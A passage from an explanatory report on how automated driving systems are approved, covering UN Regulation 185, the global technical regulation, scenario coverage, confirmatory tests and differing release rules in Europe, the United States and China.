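where v_rel is the difference in speed. This corresponds to reacting within 0.35 seconds and then braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the lane-keeping car is 72 km/h faster, it must avoid a crash when the other car enters more than about 2 seconds, or 40 metres, ahead. The rule also requires that the car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Engineers know exactly what counts as a pass, but the formula covers one event on one kind of road.

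A French government paper, *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, notes that physical tests, regulations and even simulation can in practice cover only a limited number of scenarios. Any list short enough to fit into a legal text will leave out most of what a robotaxi encounters.

The main argument against leaving the target open is that assessors may accept different targets. Under the 1958 agreement, other members that apply R185 have to recognise an approval, so a manufacturer could take its safety case to the least demanding authority first, and that authority could in effect set the standard for many countries. When a Swiss representative asked about the competencies that R185 requires of approval authorities, a British representative explained that they apply only to the authority granting the approval, not to those receiving it. An authority that doubts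 another's judgement may therefore have neither the staff nor the documents to examine it.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation has the opposite worry, that an assessor could always ask for more. The GTR gives no benchmark for "sufficient" validation and no guidance on how many scenarios are enough, so manufacturers face what the alliance calls an "infinite test space". The alliance also doubts that any jurisdiction currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the rules envisage. Engineers at the companies had described similar uncertainty about acceptance criteria in interviews.

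The alliance wants objective, scenario-based performance measures and practical guidance on when a scenario set is sufficient, but it does not ask for a single coverage percentage. It also wants to keep the freedom to choose methods. These requests partly conflict, because more objective measures leave less freedom. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the parameter ranges and pass/fail limits for common events such as cut-ins, and leave the other scenarios to the manufacturer. Assessors could then compare at least part of each safety case.

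Assessors could also check the manufacturer's list of scenarios themselves. SAE's *ADS: Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026) proposed letting assessors identify situations missing from the evidence and request tests of those situations, or vary the conditions of existing tests. R185 and the GTR also provide for confirmatory tests. Under the European Commission's *ADS: Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), assessors could choose these tests based on the description of the ADS and the claims in its safety case. They could run the tests virtually or set them at or outside the ODD boundary.

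Confirmatory tests would make it harder to pass with a selective list of scenarios, but a small number of them can expose only frequent failures. If an assessor drew 60 scenarios at random from the declared ODD and the vehicle passed them all, the assessor could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 5% of scenarios. Countries can also decide not to run these tests.

### Work that continues after adoption

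Some of the assessment rules in R185 are still unsettled. A British paper from September 2026 identified requirements with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. It raised the question of whether to keep, change or remove the assessment section, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That section contains the provisions on combined coverage and on reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions.

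Japan has proposed a review of end-to-end systems, whose decisions are harder to reproduce and trace. The review would first identify the problems, then discuss whether such systems need separate requirements. The UK and its approval authority are considering whether a supplier could obtain separate approval for an ADS, which a vehicle maker would then install. One audit could serve several vehicle models, but the British paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

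The Netherlands has presented an idea for managing AI by auditing company processes, including how companies control changes, without new approval for each model update. This would suit developers who release software often, but they would have to catch side effects like Waymo's school-bus fault themselves, without an outside assessor checking each version.

GRVA has also set up workshops on applying the rules and a task force on exchanging scenario-related information. If authorities shared the scenarios that exposed failures, they could end up with similar lists even without a common target. The follow-up drafting group will first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the agenda listed by GlobalAutoRegs includes safety-case provisions.

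### Release rules in Europe, the United States and China

The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, include an indicative acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, although a manufacturer may justify another measure. Showing that rate at 95% confidence by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, nearly three times as long as RAND's 275-million-mile drive. A regulator can therefore set a numerical limit on risk without setting a minimum for coverage, but the manufacturer still needs a convincing way to connect its scenario tests to that limit. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published guidance on the regulation, with appendices on scenario coverage and safety targets.

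EU rules at first limited manufacturers to registering 1,500 vehicles of a type per year under a small-series scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) made unlimited numbers possible for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The EU prescribes a basic list of test scenarios for this function. For example, testers must place the smallest object the system can detect in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the top and bottom of ramps, and check that the car stops. The manufacturer selects the scenarios that fit its ODD, while the approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and may request more tests.

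This is closer to a fixed coverage target than anything in R185. It is practical because a parking area is small, speeds are low and a car that stops is usually safe. The system must also avoid every collision with objects that enter its path in the direction of travel, which no vehicle could do at 130 km/h.

Driver assistance falls under UN Regulation No. 171. According to the text on EUR-Lex, only an automated driving system (ADS) may let the driver disengage from the driving task, so a manufacturer releasing driver assistance can rely partly on the driver to notice what the system misses. It can no longer do so if it later turns the same software into a Level 3 motorway pilot.

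The United States endorsed the GTR, but US manufacturers still certify their own vehicles. By law, federal safety standards must be objective enough for a manufacturer to determine whether it complies, and a requirement for "reasonable coverage" does not meet that test. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported ratifying the GTR but opposes any implementation that conflicts with self-certification. It suggests that safety cases fit better in a rule on documents that NHTSA could audit than in a vehicle standard that requires approval before sale. The association of US vehicle administrators, AAMVA (2026), favoured performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

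The alliance also warns that safety cases and internal records could become evidence in American lawsuits. A good coverage report lists the boxes that the tests never reached. That list helps engineers decide what to test next, but after a crash in one of those boxes it would also help a lawyer suing the manufacturer. A manufacturer that fears this has a reason to define fewer boxes or write less down.

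For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which manufacturers will not need to follow before a release. It opened a public docket on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety cases, advanced test methods, work zones and post-crash behaviour. Waymo's freeway recalls and the Cruise dragging incident show why work zones and post-crash behaviour are included.

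China helped to draft the GTR. In June its industry ministry announced that mandatory national standards would build on the GTR with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems and for user training, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, which applies to cars, buses and lorries.

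China also has separate standards for test methods. *SevDiff* reports that GB/T 44719-2024 covers road tests of automated functions, and that GB/T 47025-2026 covers simulation and recognises synthetic scenarios as part of the national assessment. Manufacturers there could use generated scenarios to fill boxes missing from their recordings. But generative simulators can produce many artefacts, as in the WM-Cov study, so assessors would have to check whether the generated scenes are plausible before counting them as coverage.
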